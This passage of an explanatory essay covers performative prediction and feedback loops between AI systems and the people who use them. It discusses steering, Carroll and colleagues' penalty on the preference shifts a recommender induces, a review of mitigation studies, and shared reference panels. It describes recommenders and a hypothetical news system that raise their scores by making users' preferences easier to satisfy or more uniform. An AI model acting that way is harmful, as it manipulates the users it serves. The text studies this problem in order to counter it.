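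A stable system may still predict poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) measures each model's error on the data that its own use would produce. In one of its examples, once ε exceeds half of γ/β, the only stable model has the largest error of any model. Retraining still converges for some of these values of ε, so it could lead a developer to that model.

Training directly for the lowest error after release can favour a model that makes outcomes easier to predict over one whose predictions match them, as Perdomo and colleagues' coin example shows. If the coin's feature and the model's prediction both influence the outcome with a strength of 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads for one kind of coin, which matches how often it lands heads. The model with the lowest error predicts 83%, but the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its mean squared error is still slightly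 lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because its prediction makes the coin more one-sided and so easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this effect steering and distinguish it from learning, in which a system fits people's judgements as they are. A system that steers changes those judgements so that they are easier to predict. If a company rewarded a news system only for predicting its readers' priorities, the system could score better by making those priorities more uniform.

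### Penalising shifts that the system causes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to remove the reward for steering users' preferences. A developer first uses records of past choices to train a model of how users' preferences change. Before releasing a new recommender, the developer uses this model to predict how it would change those preferences. The developer then trains the recommender to stay close to "safe shifts", which are preference changes the developer has reason to trust.

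The two baselines for safety were the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random, as a substitute for having no recommender. The penalised system was designed to suggest items that the user would value under both baselines and under their current preferences, with equal weight for all three.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement pushed most of them towards the same preferences. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were by each standard.

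| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, users were highly engaged with items that they had not valued at all at the start. With it, the sum of the three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05. That rise is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised system to maximise those same three measures. Engagement fell by 30%, which they describe as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably consider that a large loss.

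A real developer can't observe preferences directly and would have to rely on the learned model of users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised system with it, the system did almost as well, with a sum of 15.52. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised system's sum, giving 7.17 when the true value was 3.36. A developer using the model would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how much better the penalised one was.

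The researchers say that they chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, and that real people's preferences are more complicated. The penalty also discourages good changes that the developer hasn't listed as safe, so the developer has to choose a baseline, as researchers do when they judge whether a shift is a distortion.

### What companies have tested

Companies that run recommender systems have tried some remedies on real users. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* reviews 24 studies from 2019 to 2025 that tested a remedy over several rounds of retraining or in live use. Two of the 24 tested systems other than recommenders. Fourteen studies used only simulations, seven used only live tests and three used both. Seventeen of the 24 had at least one author from industry.

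Only one of the ten studies with live tests concerned news. Seven measured only the remedy's performance, such as how often users clicked. Such a test can show that a remedy doesn't drive users away, but not that it shifts their judgements less. A published test also doesn't show whether the company kept the remedy.

These 24 studies were more thorough than most. The review cites an earlier survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used fixed data and never retrained the system. Remedies can pass that kind of test and still fail in practice, since in simulations some have worked at first and stopped working after many rounds.

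Less is known about the companies behind chatbots. They use data filters, specialists and automatic checks mainly to improve answers, and any protection against the loop is a by-product. The older text they keep is an accidental reference set, but outsiders don't know how much weight it carries. None of these companies seems to have described using a panel of people unexposed to AI output, or a dated reference set, for judgements of importance.

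### Influence from other companies' systems

Panel members who have never used developer A's chatbot may still be influenced by developer B's. If B's chatbot scores the drought 10 points too high and the influence strength is 0.3, their ratings will be 3 points too high, and A will build this error into its reference set. A could look for people who use no AI at all, but they may still be influenced indirectly by reading journalists who use it.

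Even a perfect reference set can't protect A completely, because A also learns from current ratings. Suppose A and B each influence people with a strength of 0.4, and each new system adds an error of 2 points. The reference set has half the weight in training and always matches people's independent view. The table shows the errors once they stop changing.

| Who uses a reference set | A's error | B's error | Shift in people's ratings |
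|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Only A | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

When only A pays for a reference set, B's error also falls by 4 points, because B learns from people whom A now misleads less. B then has less to gain from paying for its own set. If A had only an eighth of the combined influence, its reference set would reduce the shift in people's ratings only from 8 points to 6.4. Small developers can therefore do little alone, and large ones pay for improvements that partly benefit their rivals.

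Fybish and Susnjak describe research on several models that retrain at the same time. The models may reach an equilibrium in which no developer can improve its own system by changing only that system, but under some conditions they become unstable. The equilibrium may not be good for users, for the same reason that a single stable system may not be.

Developers could share the cost of one independent panel, perhaps with public money. Each would pay less, and none could save money by leaving the work to the others. But if the panel went out of date or represented some groups poorly, every system would have the same error, and comparing companies' scores would no longer reveal it.
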